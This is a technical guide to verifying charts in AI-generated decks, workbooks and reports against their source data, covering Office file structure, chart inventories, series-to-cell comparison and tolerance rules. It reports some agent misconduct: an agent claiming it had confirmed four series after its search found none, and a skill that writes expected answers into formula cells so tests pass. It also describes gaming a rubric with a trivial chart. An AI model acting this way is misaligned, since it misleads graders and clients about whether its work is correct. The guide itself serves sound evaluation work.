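# Checking charts in AI-made reports, slide decks and workbooks against their data

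## What a chart check has to establish

Checking a chart means comparing what it shows with the data behind it. Editors and auditors have long done this by hand, a few charts at a time. There are now more charts to check because AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code interpreter or a spreadsheet program) produce whole slide decks, workbooks and written reports, often with charts in them. The finished file an agent hands over is its *deliverable*. The grader, who may be a person or a program, has to decide whether the numbers in each chart are right and whether the chart presents them fairly.

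A chart needs its own check because software draws a bar of the wrong height as crisply as one of the right height. A reader can spot a spelling mistake by reading the paragraph, but may see nothing wrong in an inaccurate chart. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chart from an AI model can look plausible even when it is drawn from wrong numbers. The problem is older than these models. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) uses the word "mirage" for a chart that seems, on a quick reading, to support some message but loses that support on a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis.

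Readers often don't examine charts closely. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in charting to analyse data about films or cars with ChatGPT. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. Three coders with design experience judged 22 of the charts unusable and another 20 of little use, and counted an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart. Participants still rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5, and the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data across all 60 sessions. One participant, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws, called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand". ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as a problem, though it often offered an optional improvement.

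The sample was small and young, and the researchers recruited only people who had never made charts in tools such as Excel or Tableau, so a finance director may well be better at reading charts. But the evidence linking looks to trust extends beyond novices. *Trustworthy by Design* (2025), a survey of what makes viewers trust a visualization, found that clean and attractive designs raise trust. If that holds for business documents, an agent that gets better at formatting will win more trust whether or not its numbers improve.

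### A revenue chart with a stale title

The following sections all use the same example. An agent has made a slide with a column chart of a company's revenue over four quarters. An earlier draft of the figures had 118 for the fourth quarter, but the final number is 110. The agent wrote the slide's title from the draft and never updated the title.

| Revenue, $ million | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Growth, Q1 to Q4 |
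|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final figures | 102 | 104 | 107 | 110 | 7.8% |
| Earlier draft | 102 | 104 | 107 | 118 | 15.7% |

The title, "Revenue up 16% since Q1", was correct after rounding for the draft figures, but it gives twice the company's growth in the final figures. This error is in the largest type on the slide, even though the four bars below it may be accurate.

### From the source document to the sentence

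The numbers on such a slide start in a source document, for example a set of accounts. The agent copies or calculates them into *source cells*, the spreadsheet cells that the chart should plot. The chart refers to those cells and keeps its own copy of the values. Software then turns the file into the image a reader sees (*rendering*). Finally, the agent writes a sentence about the image in a title, caption or summary. McNutt and colleagues trace mirages through similar stages, from curating data through wrangling and visualizing it to reading the result, and find that errors can enter at each one.

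How much of this route a grader can inspect depends on how the agent made the chart. A *native chart* is a chart object that contains its own data and can be opened and edited in Office software. A *picture chart* is an image with no data behind it in the file. A *drawn chart* is an imitation made of rectangles, lines and text boxes, which can be edited but store no plotted values. The grader can read the numbers directly from a native chart, but has to recover them from the pixels of a picture chart or the shapes of a drawn one.

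When an agent takes numbers from a source document and puts them into cells, it can misread a digit, take the wrong year, confuse thousands with millions, or use an outdated draft. It can also find the right numbers and combine them badly. McNutt and colleagues give an example from a dataset of country statistics. A line chart of total world energy use plunges in 2012 because most countries have no entry for that year. Switching from the total to the average doesn't fix the problem, because the remaining countries are rich ones with high energy use, so the line shoots upward. Both lines match their cells, and an AI model can make such a choice without mentioning it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the annual values in one and summed them in the other. To catch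 these errors, a grader needs *reference values*, the numbers the chart should show, worked out independently of the agent. For the revenue chart they are 102, 104, 107 and 110.

Errors can also enter between the cells and the chart. A native chart plots one or more *series* (a series is one set of values, such as the bars of one colour), and each series normally points to a range of cells. In a chart of quarterly figures, the fourth quarter disappears if the range stops one cell short, and every bar stands over the wrong quarter if the values start a row later than the labels. The file also holds *cached values*, a saved copy of the plotted numbers, which can be older than the cells, so the slide may still draw 118 when the workbook has 110. If the agent types the numbers straight into the chart, later corrections in the workbook never reach it. To guard against typed-in numbers, *DV-World*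 (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 260 charting tasks, asks agents to link new spreadsheet charts to cell ranges. No system tested scored above 40.48 out of 100 on the spreadsheet tasks, but that score combines data accuracy with design and repair work, so it doesn't show how often the links were broken.

A chart can mislead even when its stored values are correct. If the revenue bars are drawn on an axis that starts at 100, the first bar is 2 units tall and the last is 10, so a 7.8% rise looks like a fivefold one. This is a *misleading encoding*, a visual choice that makes correct data look like something else. Charts can also have plainer faults. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can find and fix faulty charts. It uses ten kinds of planted flaw, including swapped legend labels, a missing series and an axis limit that cuts off a data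 point.

The error in the example is in the chart's title, and whether a grader notices it depends on what they compare. If the bars show the final figures, they match the cells, and the grader will find the error only by working out the growth rate and comparing it with the title. If the agent had also left 118 in the workbook, the cells, stored values, bars and title would all agree, and the right number would appear only in the accounts. A pass on one link therefore gives no assurance about the rest, and agreement within the deliverable is weaker evidence than it looks.

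### Who does the grading

Most current graders use a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria, each covering a dimension of quality such as correctness or clarity. In grading deliverables, a *rubric criterion* is a single statement that the grader marks as met or not met, such as "The growth rate in the title matches the plotted values."

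A human expert can apply such a criterion, but slowly. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals ranked unlabelled deliverables from their own fields, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the paper's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These figures measure preferences between whole pieces of work, including their style and layout, so they are a poor guide to whether experts would disagree about the height of a bar. They do suggest that a human verdict on a whole deck is not precise enough to find one wrong number in it.

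A program takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, provided it has something exact to compare. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet work, a program compares each cell of the agent's workbook with a reference file. For charts, the benchmark uses a *VLM judge* instead, on the grounds that chart types, layouts and formatting vary too much for fixed rules. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text; a VLM judge is one used to grade a rendered chart or slide. The judge in *SpreadsheetBench 2* returns a pass or a fail for each criterion.

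The argument for the judge is sound for layout but weaker for numbers, since a program can read the values stored in a native chart however the chart looks. For newly created charts, Meng and colleagues use a program to compare the agent's table of values with a reference table, within a tolerance, and a model to score the chart against a rubric that experts wrote. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, rubric scores tracked human judgement closely (Kendall's tau was 0.77, where 1 means two rankings match exactly). That agreement does not show that a grader reads values correctly, because the grader could share people's habit of not recalculating the growth rate.

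### Why the grade counts twice

The obvious use of a grade is to decide whether to accept the work. If the grader passes a revenue slide that shows the wrong growth rate, the slide goes to the board with that error.

Developers also use grades to train the agent through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the basic method. A language model that is not itself being trained scores each response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the combined score becomes the reward. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) applies this method. The agent produces eight responses to each prompt, and a model judges every criterion for each response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, minus penalties, and cannot fall below zero. The main criteria are weighted 1.0,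 0.6 or 0.3 according to severity. Training then favours the responses that score better than others in their group.

A scheme like that could score the revenue slide on three criteria: the bars match the accounts (weight 1.0), the title's growth rate matches the bars (1.0), and the axes have labels (0.3). If the slide fails only on its title, it should earn 1.3 out of 2.3, or 0.57. A judge that never recalculates the growth rate will give it the full 1.0, the same as a slide with the correct title. Training then does not favor the correct slide, and any difference in reward has to come from something the judge does check, like the labels.

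Some evidence suggests that rewards of this kind improve form more than factual accuracy. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on written instructions in which the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Criteria about style, phrasing and format gained most, while some criteria about content and fact remained unresolved. This evidence is weak because the run involved no charts and scores from a second judge gave only inconclusive support for the gain.

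Feedback can also change an agent without retraining the underlying model. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a grader's scores and written criticisms to revise the agent's instructions and reusable skills. The system also revises the grader, in alternate rounds, because a weak agent may fail in obvious ways while a stronger one can make plausible mistakes, such as a wrong number in a polished chart, that take closer inspection to find.

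### The comparison that is mostly missing

The basic test is to extract the numbers from the finished chart and compare them with the source. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, concludes that "no widely adopted mechanism yet re-extracts the data from an edited chart" to compare it with the source.

The sentence concerns only edits to existing scientific figures, and it comes from a survey that mainly covers computational research on AI and machine learning, not business slide decks. It is also based on the authors' reading of the literature rather than a count. They coded 26 works in detail, on matters such as released code and the degree of human involvement, but did not code the accuracy of charts. They make a similar observation about newly generated charts, where the checks they found inspect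 the rendered image for readability and plausibility but do not recalculate the plotted values from the data.

Research on chart editing comes close to one of the exceptions that "widely adopted" allows. *ChartRevise* (Tang, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) has a model inspect the plotting code before and after an edit. The model looks for the requested change and for "coupled updates", which are changes nobody asked for but the edit makes necessary, such as removing the legend entry of a deleted series. The stale revenue title is a missed coupled update, because it should have changed when somebody corrected 118 to 110. But the protocol does not recover the data from the finished chart.

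The evaluator that Liu and colleagues built does recover it. It runs the plotting code that the model under test submits, extracts the titles, legends, axis settings and plotted values from the resulting figure, and compares them with those of a correct version. By that standard, the best model they tested fully repaired 47.4% of the flawed charts when it had to find the faults itself, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's review of its own work. But the evaluator has a correct copy of every chart and can run the code that draws the submitted one. A grader with a finished deck usually has neither the correct copies nor the code, so it has to find the charts in the file, extract their numbers, and work out what those numbers should have been.

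## Find every chart and tell native charts from pictures

The grader first lists every chart in the deliverable, because a chart missing from the list won't be checked. Each entry gives the chart's page and its form (native, picture or drawn), which determines how the grader gets the numbers.

An inventory of charts needs both the rendered page and the file. The revenue chart looks the same on screen whether the agent made a chart object, pasted in an image from a plotting library or lined up four blue rectangles. The file shows which of these the agent did, but nothing in it labels four rectangles as a chart.

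### Where a native chart sits in the file

PowerPoint, Excel and Word files (.pptx, .xlsx and .docx) are ZIP archives of mostly XML files. Each file inside the archive is a *part*. One part refers to another through a *relationship*, an entry in a companion file that pairs an identifier, such as `rId2`, with a target.

On a slide, a native chart sits inside a *graphic frame*, a container that can also hold a table or a diagram. *Graphic Frame*, a documentation page for the Python PowerPoint library python-pptx, gives the nesting as `p:graphicFrame`, then `a:graphic`, then `a:graphicData`. The `uri` attribute on `a:graphicData` identifies the type of content. For an ordinary chart, it ends in `drawingml/2006/chart`, and the `c:chart` element inside has a relationship ID that points to the chart part. This part contains the chart's type, axes, series and cached values. The same chart object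 can appear almost unchanged in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so the same code can read all three once it has found the chart part.

For the revenue slide, `ppt/slides/slide3.xml` might link to `ppt/charts/chart1.xml`, which in turn links to a small spreadsheet in `ppt/embeddings`. These names are only conventions, so a program should follow the relationships instead of searching by file name.

The spreadsheet at the end is the *embedded workbook*, which opens when a user chooses to edit the chart's data. docx4java's *externalData (External Data Relationship)*, a copy of the file standard's text, also allows a link to a spreadsheet in another file. The inventory should record any such link. If the link points to a folder on the agent's machine, the client will still see the chart, because the deck contains the cached values, but can't edit the data. Excel charts don't need a second workbook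 because they refer to cells by formula.

In an Excel workbook, a worksheet refers to a drawing part, which holds the graphic frames that refer to the chart parts. A chart can also have its own sheet, which a program that loops only over worksheets will miss. Microsoft's *2.1.7.7 Chart Sheet* describes this sheet as a separate part that has its own drawings and that the workbook refers to directly. The page covers the binary .xlsb format, but .xlsx files have the same arrangement. In Word, charts can be in headers, footers and text boxes as well as in the body.

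According to Microsoft's *2.1.23 Part 1 Section 14.2.1, Chart Part*, a chart part can refer to a separate chart drawing part, which holds text boxes and lines added on top of the chart. A typed "+16%" above the revenue bars could be stored there instead of in the slide's own XML.

Finally, a slide can contain a whole Excel file as an OLE object (Object Linking and Embedding, an older way to place one program's document inside another's). *Manage OLE*, from the manual for Aspose's commercial document library, gives an example of an embedded Excel chart. The slide shows a preview image, while the numbers are in the embedded file. python-pptx's *Source code for pptx.shapes.graphfrm* gives OLE objects their own types, separate from charts, so a test for charts alone won't find them. The grader should extract the embedded file and search it like any other workbook.

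### Pictures, picture fills and drawn charts

The same revenue chart could appear in any of these forms:

| Form | In a slide | In a workbook | In a Word document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native chart | `p:graphicFrame` with a reference to a chart part | `xdr:graphicFrame` with the same kind of reference | `w:drawing` with the same kind of reference |
| Picture | `p:pic` | `xdr:pic` | `pic:pic` inside `w:drawing` |
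| Picture used as a shape's fill | `p:sp` with `a:blipFill` | `xdr:sp` with `a:blipFill` | `wps:wsp` with `a:blipFill` |
| Drawn chart | several `p:sp` and `p:cxnSp`, often in a group | several `xdr:sp` and `xdr:cxnSp` | several `wps:wsp`, often in a group |

A rectangle filled with an image looks exactly like an inserted picture, but a search for picture objects won't find it. An image can also be the slide's background, or be in the layout or master that the slide is built on.

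*PPT-Eval* includes a coded criterion for detecting pictures, written for an image-rotation task, that can also be used to find charts inserted as pictures. The code accepts any shape on a slide that has python-pptx's type number for pictures, 13, as well as other shapes that expose an image or have a picture as their fill. If it finds no picture, it returns a score of 0 and lists every shape it examined, which makes a wrong result easy to trace.

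This code isn't enough for an inventory. It examines only the top level of the slide, so it would miss a picture inside a group. It also tests only the first picture, which is fine for a slide with one image but not for a page of charts. The fill test relies on the printed name of the fill type, so a grader who reuses it should first try it on a slide with a known picture fill.

Code like this needs testing even when it looks right. Language models drafted the rubrics for *PPT-Eval*, including the code, and human experts corrected more than 81% of the drafts. One draft tried to read bullet points in a way that python-pptx doesn't support. Another had faulty code for finding a hyperlink. The experts rewrote it to look up the target through the file's relationships, which is also how a slide refers to a chart.

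Charts drawn from ordinary shapes are harder to find because the file doesn't identify them as charts. Their bars usually share a width and a bottom edge, differ in height, and have short labels underneath. Office measures shapes in units of 1/914,400 inch. If an agent draws the revenue chart at 40,000 units per $1 million, the rectangles are 4,080,000, 4,160,000, 4,280,000 and 4,400,000 units high. A program can look for three or more aligned rectangles with dates or numbers nearby. It will flag some timelines and tables by mistake and miss line charts made from freeform curves. Somebody still has to check its candidates against the rendered page.

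### The newer Office chart format

python-pptx recognizes a frame as a chart only if its `uri` equals the address of the chart format that came with Office 2007. Office 2016 added another format, often called ChartEx, for types such as treemap, sunburst, histogram, waterfall and funnel. Its frames have a `uri` ending in `drawing/2014/chartex`, so the library's chart test returns false for them and their shape type is empty, as with a SmartArt diagram.

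A developer who relies on Microsoft's documentation can also miss the newer charts. Microsoft's *2.1.1207 Part 1 Section 20.1.2.2.17, graphicData (Graphic Object Data)* lists seven kinds of content for the element inside a graphic frame, but not these charts. A separate Microsoft page gives their content type as `application/vnd.ms-office.chartex+xml`, a string that a program can search for in the archive. Code for the older format won't find the values, because in Microsoft's *2.24.3.11 CT_ChartSpace* the data is in its own `chartData` element, separate from the chart's layout.

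PowerPoint usually saves newer chart types, such as the waterfall charts common in finance decks, in an `mc:AlternateContent` block. The block contains the chart for programs that can draw it and a fallback picture for the rest. Code that skips the block misses the chart, and code that reads only the fallback reports an editable chart as a picture.

This difference may have caused a failure in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. The task asked for a sunburst chart, which shows a hierarchy as rings, of spending by department, category and subcategory. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, found that neither openpyxl nor xlsxwriter, the Python libraries its prompt named, could make one. It considered using a Matplotlib image or nested doughnut charts, but rejected both because the task asked for a sunburst. It then unpacked the workbook, wrote a part called `chartEx1.xml` as raw XML, added the relationships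 and content types, and zipped everything up again. The agent checked that the archive was intact and contained the new part, but not that any program recognized the chart. The evaluator reported "no chart objects to export", and the attempt failed completely.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* concludes that nested doughnuts would have looked similar and probably earned partial credit. That's sensible advice for an agent, but a grader can't tell from the evaluator's message whether the chart is malformed or is sound but in a format that the exporter can't read. A malformed chart is quite possible. PowerPoint, for instance, treats a file as corrupt if a newer chart lacks its companion parts for style and colours, and an agent writing raw XML can easily leave out something like that. Opening the workbook in a current copy of Excel would show which it is. Until somebody does, the inventory entry should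 read "chart part present, not readable with this tool" rather than "no chart".

Searches can also fail on the older format. In another case from the benchmark, an agent combined two bar charts and tried to confirm that all four series were present. Its text search for `c:barChart` found nothing because of a namespace mismatch, and openpyxl returned only the primary chart's series. The agent then claimed that it had confirmed all four in the XML. A program should parse the XML and match the full namespace, because the short prefix can vary between files. It should also list every plot that the chart combines.

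### Deciding whether a picture is a chart

Most decks contain logos, photographs and diagrams, so the grader has to pick out the images that are charts. If the agent's plotting code is available, the grader can start with that. A line that saves a figure as `revenue.png` identifies one chart, and the grader can compare that file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) with the hash of each image in the deck. A match confirms that the image is that chart, but the hashes may differ even for the same chart if software compressed or resized the image. Without the code, the image's metadata can help, since Matplotlib normally writes its own name into the PNG files it saves.

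Alt text is the description an author attaches to an image for screen readers. Office files store it in the `descr` attribute. Alt text like "Column chart of quarterly revenue" suggests that the image is a chart, but the agent wrote that text and could have written "image" or nothing instead. A grader can use alt text to add an image to the inventory, but should never use it to leave one out.

For each remaining image, the grader can use an image classifier or a VLM to determine only whether it plots quantities and, if so, how many separate charts it contains. Supplying the rendered page along with the extracted image helps. The extracted image may have more detail, but it may also include a panel that readers never see, because PowerPoint can keep the cropped parts of a picture in the file. If the result is uncertain, the image should go on the list, since leaving out a chart means its errors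 would go unchecked, while including a diagram by mistake adds only one unnecessary check.

A PDF has no chart objects. A *raster* chart in a PDF is an embedded image, which a program can extract and classify like any other image. A *vector* chart consists of lines, filled shapes and text mixed in with the page's other drawing commands, so extracting images won't find it. The grader has to render each page to find these charts, then read their vector data, where the labels are often still text and the bars have exact coordinates. If the agent exported the PDF from a deck, it's worth asking for the deck, because the PDF doesn't include the charts' stored data.

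### Assembling the inventory

The full procedure has five steps:

1. List every part in the archive by content type, and pick out the charts in both formats, the images and the embedded files.
2. Go through every slide, layout, worksheet, chart sheet and document section, including groups and hidden pages, and follow each relationship to its target.
3. Match the two lists. A chart part that no page refers to is a leftover that readers never see, and a reference without a part is a broken chart.
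4. Render every page, including hidden ones, and have a person or a VLM count the charts on it.
5. Look again at each page where the count and the inventory differ.

The last two steps catch most of what the code missed, especially drawn charts. They also catch charts that are in the file but not visible on the page, such as a native chart hidden behind another shape.

The inventory should come from the file as the agent delivered it, because opening and saving the file in another program may remove content that the program doesn't support.

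### Native charts can still be wrong

A complete inventory shows which charts the client can edit, but not whether they are right. Chen, Bu and colleagues (2026) keep these questions separate in *Slide2PPT*, which describes a system that rebuilds an image of a slide as an editable PowerPoint file. They use separate measures for whether the file opens, how closely the rendered slide matches the original image, and which native objects the file contains.

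A single image-similarity score cannot replace an inventory of a file's native charts. On 80 scientific figures, the commercial converter WPS AIPPT scored 0.85 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, and *Slide2PPT* scored 0.80. But the converter's files contained no native charts, so a grader who relied on that score would prefer the output with no chart data to edit. Of the other four image measures, the converter did better on one, *Slide2PPT* did better on two, and they tied on one.

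Counts of native charts can mislead. Given the same 80 figures, five models produced a total of 77 native charts with the structured method of Chen and colleagues, and 24 when they wrote the PowerPoint-generating code directly. Broken files explain part of the gap, because direct code produced a readable file only 62% of the time. Per 100 readable files, the structured method still produced about 19 native charts, compared with about 10 for direct code. But a system can raise its count by splitting one chart in two or turning a diagram into a chart. Chen and colleagues also point out that a native chart can contain incorrect values, and their experiment didn't compare the recovered series with source data. Because the experiment starts from images, it doesn't show how often agents paste in pictures when they build a deck from data.

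A native chart on the revenue slide with a cached fourth-quarter value of 118 would pass the inventory, but that value would not match the source cells.

### When a picture should lose marks

Whether a picture chart is a fault depends on what the client will do with the file. If a finance team updates the deck every quarter, a picture is a defect. Correcting 118 to 110 in a native chart means editing one cell, but with a picture somebody has to find the plotting code and run it again, and with a chart drawn from shapes they have to resize a rectangle and retype its label.

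For a printed or static report, a picture is usually acceptable and sometimes better. It looks the same on every machine, and it can show statistical plots that Office can't make. It also doesn't carry an embedded workbook, whereas a chart pasted from Excel can bring the whole source workbook with it, including confidential sheets that the client never meant to send out.

Asking the agent for a picture's data and plotting code is fairer than penalizing every picture. Native charts are easier for the grader to check, but the reader of a static report loses nothing when a chart is a picture. If neither the data nor the code is available and nobody can read the values precisely enough, the grader should mark the numbers as unverified rather than assume they are correct.

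The task should explain how the charts will be used and what that requires, for example, "The client will update this deck each quarter, so every chart must be a native PowerPoint chart with its data embedded." For a static report, it could say, "Charts may be images; supply the data and plotting code separately." The task should also name an acceptable substitute in case the available tools can't make the requested chart. In the sunburst case, the agent wouldn't have had to guess if the task had said that an image or a nested doughnut was acceptable.

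The scoring in *PPT-Eval* can be used to match the penalty for an uneditable chart to the client's need to edit it. It separates critical criteria, which cover the core of a task, from non-critical ones, which cover desirable extras. Where a rubric has both, the score is the average on the critical criteria minus 0.3 times the shortfall on the non-critical ones, with a floor of zero. Suppose a slide meets all its critical criteria and one of two non-critical ones, failing only the criterion that the chart be editable. It scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. If the client has to update the chart, editability should be a critical criterion, so that failing it lowers the score much more.

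The criterion should also name the chart, as in "The quarterly revenue chart is native and its data can be edited." An agent could satisfy "The deck contains native charts" by adding a trivial native chart and leaving the important one as a picture. If the task doesn't say whether charts must be native, a request for an "editable deck" or a reusable workbook still implies that they should be, but a request for a PDF does not. If the request is unclear, the grader should report whether the chart is native or a picture without deducting points.

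## Compare the plotted series with the source cells

Once the grader has listed the native charts, a program can compare their stored numbers with those in the spreadsheet. This check is worth running on every listed chart, because agents tend to handle a chart's format better than its data. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, all eight models scored lower on the criteria for chart data than on those for chart format. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest gap, with 72.7 for data and 82.0 for format. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest, with 31.4 and 64.7.

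### The comparison step by step

Each series normally has three references: one to its name, one to its category labels and one to its values. In the revenue chart, the name might come from cell B1 ("Revenue"), the labels from A2:A5 (Q1 to Q4) and the values from B2:B5. The cached values sit next to the references in the chart part. The comparison has six steps:

1. List every series in every plot that the chart combines, and read its name, category and value references. In the XML these are `c:tx`, `c:cat` and `c:val`. Scatter charts use `c:xVal` and `c:yVal` for the last two.
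2. Resolve each reference to actual cells. It may contain a sheet name, a defined name or the name of another workbook.
3. Recalculate a copy of the workbook, so that every formula cell has a current result.
4. Read the cached values from the original file, along with the index number of each point.
5. Match plotted points to source cells by series name and category.
6. Compare each pair within a tolerance. Then list any plotted points without a source cell and any source cells without a plotted point.

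Step 4 uses the original file because Excel refreshes a chart's cache when it saves a workbook. A grader who recalculates and saves first will erase the evidence of a stale cache. The index numbers matter because the cache can skip blank cells. If Q2 is blank, the file may list only points 0, 2 and 3, and a program that reads them into a plain list will put Q3's revenue under Q2.

When resolving references, the program should compare cells and not the text of the formulas. *HybridCUA*, a 2026 paper on agents that work through both the screen and the command line, includes a note that openpyxl puts quotation marks around sheet names in series references. `'Revenue'!$B$2:$B$5` and `Revenue!$B$2:$B$5` are the same four cells, but a text comparison would report a difference. (*HybridCUA* (2026) gives its agent a way to strip the quotation marks before matching.)

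Merged cells cause similar trouble in charts with two levels of labels, such as years above quarters. Only the top-left cell of a merged block holds a value, so the program has to copy "2025" across the other three quarters before it can tell one year's Q2 from another's.

Matching by position can report false errors and miss real ones. If the agent sorts the revenue bars from largest to smallest, a positional check compares 110 with 102, 107 with 104 and so on, and reports four errors in a correct chart. If the names of the revenue and costs series are swapped, a positional check of the values finds no error. Matching by name gets both cases right. The program should ignore differences in spacing and capitalization, but if two series share a name or a label has no match, it should report the problem instead of matching by position.

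### Recalculate before reading formulas

A formula cell can hold both the formula and the result of its last calculation. Excel and LibreOffice save both, but openpyxl saves only the formula. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records spreadsheet traps found while building a system that generates practice tasks for computer-use agents and programs to score them. One is that openpyxl returns a formula's text by default. With `data_only=True` it returns the saved result instead, but only if Excel or LibreOffice has opened and saved the file.

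If the agent wrote the workbook with openpyxl and the four revenue cells contain formulas that add up regional figures, a grader who reads it with `data_only=True` gets four empty values even though the formulas are correct. Because that option also discards the formulas, Wang and colleagues advise loading the file twice, once for the formulas and once for the results. A skill file (a set of written instructions for an agent) in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) includes a warning that saving a workbook loaded with `data_only=True` destroys its formulas without any error message, so the grader should work only on copies.

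Recalculation needs a spreadsheet program. The agent in *Skill Transfer* (2026) has a separate script for this step. In *SheetAlign*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) recalculate each finished workbook in Microsoft Excel on Windows before comparing it with the reference. Excel is the safer choice if the client uses Excel. LibreOffice is free and easier to run on a server, but it doesn't support every Excel function. A grader who uses it should set its option for recalculating Excel files on opening to "always".

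The choice of spreadsheet program may affect scores a little. Wang, Gan and Qi list two published results for GPT-4o on an earlier spreadsheet benchmark, 16.8% with LibreOffice and 18.4% with Excel. Other differences between the set-ups could explain a gap that small, but a grader should still use the same program for all the agents it compares.

Recalculation is still necessary when a formula has a saved result. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes a skill for environments without LibreOffice, in which a script works out the expected answer in Python and writes it into the file as the formula's saved result, so that tests that read saved results will pass. The number may well be right, but it comes from the script, and only recalculation will show whether the formula gives the same answer. Formulas that use today's date or random numbers change at every recalculation, so the grader should check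 for those before calling a difference an error.

### A tolerance rule

Two copies of a number can differ slightly because of rounding. The grader can accept a plotted value if

|plotted − source| ≤ max(A, R × |source|), with A = 0.5 × U × 10^(−D)

D is the number of decimals displayed, and U is the size of the displayed unit in the source's units. A is therefore half a unit in the last displayed digit. R is a relative tolerance for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and 10^(−9) is enough. The plotted and source values must both be in the source's units before the comparison.

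If the source gives revenue as 110.3 in $ million and the label shows "110", then D is 0, U is 1 and A is 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is within A, so the label passes. A label of "118" would fail. If the source stores the same revenue in dollars, U is 1,000,000 and A is 500,000. For a growth rate stored as 0.0784 and shown as 7.8%, D is 1, U is 0.01 and A is 0.0005. The displayed value of 0.078 passes, but the draft's 0.157 fails.

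The display allowance, A, is for numbers that somebody may have rounded, such as printed labels and typed-in values. A cached value that comes from a cell should have the cell's full precision, so A should be close to zero for those values, say 10^(−9). It shouldn't be exactly zero, because the relative part of the tolerance is zero when the source value is 0. If a cell contains 110.3 and the cache contains 110, the cached value is out of date or somebody typed it in, even though the two look identical on the slide.

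A large relative allowance makes the check useless for charts like this one. At 5%, the fourth-quarter value can be off by 5.5, so the third quarter's 107 would pass in its place, and a chart with the two quarters swapped would pass in full. At 10%, the stale 118 would pass too.

Rounding values to a fixed number of decimals before comparing them can hide real differences. The comparison program that Wang, Gan and Qi use rounds every number to two decimals. That suits amounts of money, but growth rates of 7.8% and 8.2%, stored as fractions, both become 0.08. Rounding can also make nearly equal numbers look different, since 2.3449 becomes 2.34 and 2.3451 becomes 2.35.

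### Four copies of the same number

A slide deck can involve four copies of the fourth-quarter figure that don't all match. Suppose the agent corrects the embedded workbook with openpyxl but doesn't update the chart part. The bar is still labeled "118", so the agent types "110" over the label.

| Copy | Q4 revenue, $ million | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source workbook | 110 | The company's own figures |
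| Embedded workbook | 110 | What the client sees on opening the chart's data |
| Cached values | 118 | The height of the bar |
| Printed data label | 110 | What the reader reads |

PowerPoint draws a chart from its cached values, so the slide shows a bar of height 118 with "110" printed on it. The bar is 10.3% taller than the third-quarter bar, but revenue rose only 2.8%. The title, "Revenue up 16% since Q1", matches the bars. A person or VLM that reads only the labels (102, 104, 107 and 110) will see no error in the data. If the client later opens the chart's data in PowerPoint, the cache updates and the last bar shrinks.

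Three comparisons cover the four copies. Comparing the source workbook with the embedded one would reveal an outdated copy, but here the two match, so a grader who stops there will pass the slide. Comparing the embedded workbook with the cache reveals the 118, and comparing the cache with the label reveals the typed "110".

An ordinary data label prints the cached value in the chosen number format. A hand-typed label is stored as text in a `c:dLbl` element with the index of its point, so a program can list these labels, extract the number from each and apply the tolerance rule. Some typed labels are harmless, such as "110 (unaudited)", but none will update if the data is later corrected. Labels can also take their text from a separate range of cells, and a number format can contain fixed text, so the format `"110"` makes Excel print 110 whatever the value is. The grader should check the rendered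 label too.

A stale cache matters less in an Excel workbook than in a deck, where it's an error the audience can see. There is no embedded copy in a workbook, and Excel redraws the chart from the cells when it opens the file. The stale cache still deserves a note, because a previewer or converter that uses it may show the old number.

### How common faults show up

| Fault | What the comparison finds |
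|---|---|
| Range one row short | All plotted values match, but one source cell has no point |
| Stale cache | The reference is right, but the cached value differs from the recalculated cell |
| Typed-in constants | The values may match, but the series has no reference, or its cells contain numbers where formulas belong |
| Swapped series | Each series matches the cells of the other |
| Hidden or filtered rows | The reference covers more rows than the chart draws |
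| Blanks plotted as zero | The chart has a zero where the cell is empty |
| Dates read as numbers | Labels or values are around 46,000 |
| Unit or percentage mismatch | Every plotted value differs from its source by the same factor, such as 100 or 1,000 |
| Broken external link | The reference names a missing file or contains `#REF!`, and only the cache is left |

A range that is too short is easy to miss because every value in the chart is correct. If the values stop at B4, the chart shows 102, 104 and 107, which all match the source cells. The program therefore has to start from the table, work out which rows belong in the chart, and check that each one is there. It should also check for extra rows. If the range runs one row too far and the next row is a total, the chart gains a fifth bar of 423.

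**Typed-in constants** can be in the chart itself, where a series holds numbers instead of a cell reference, or in the cells the chart refers to, where there are plain numbers instead of formulas. Both kinds can match the source exactly on delivery. A simple way to find them is to change an input in a copy of the workbook to a conspicuous value such as 999, recalculate, and see whether the chart changes. If it doesn't, the link is broken somewhere between the input and the chart.

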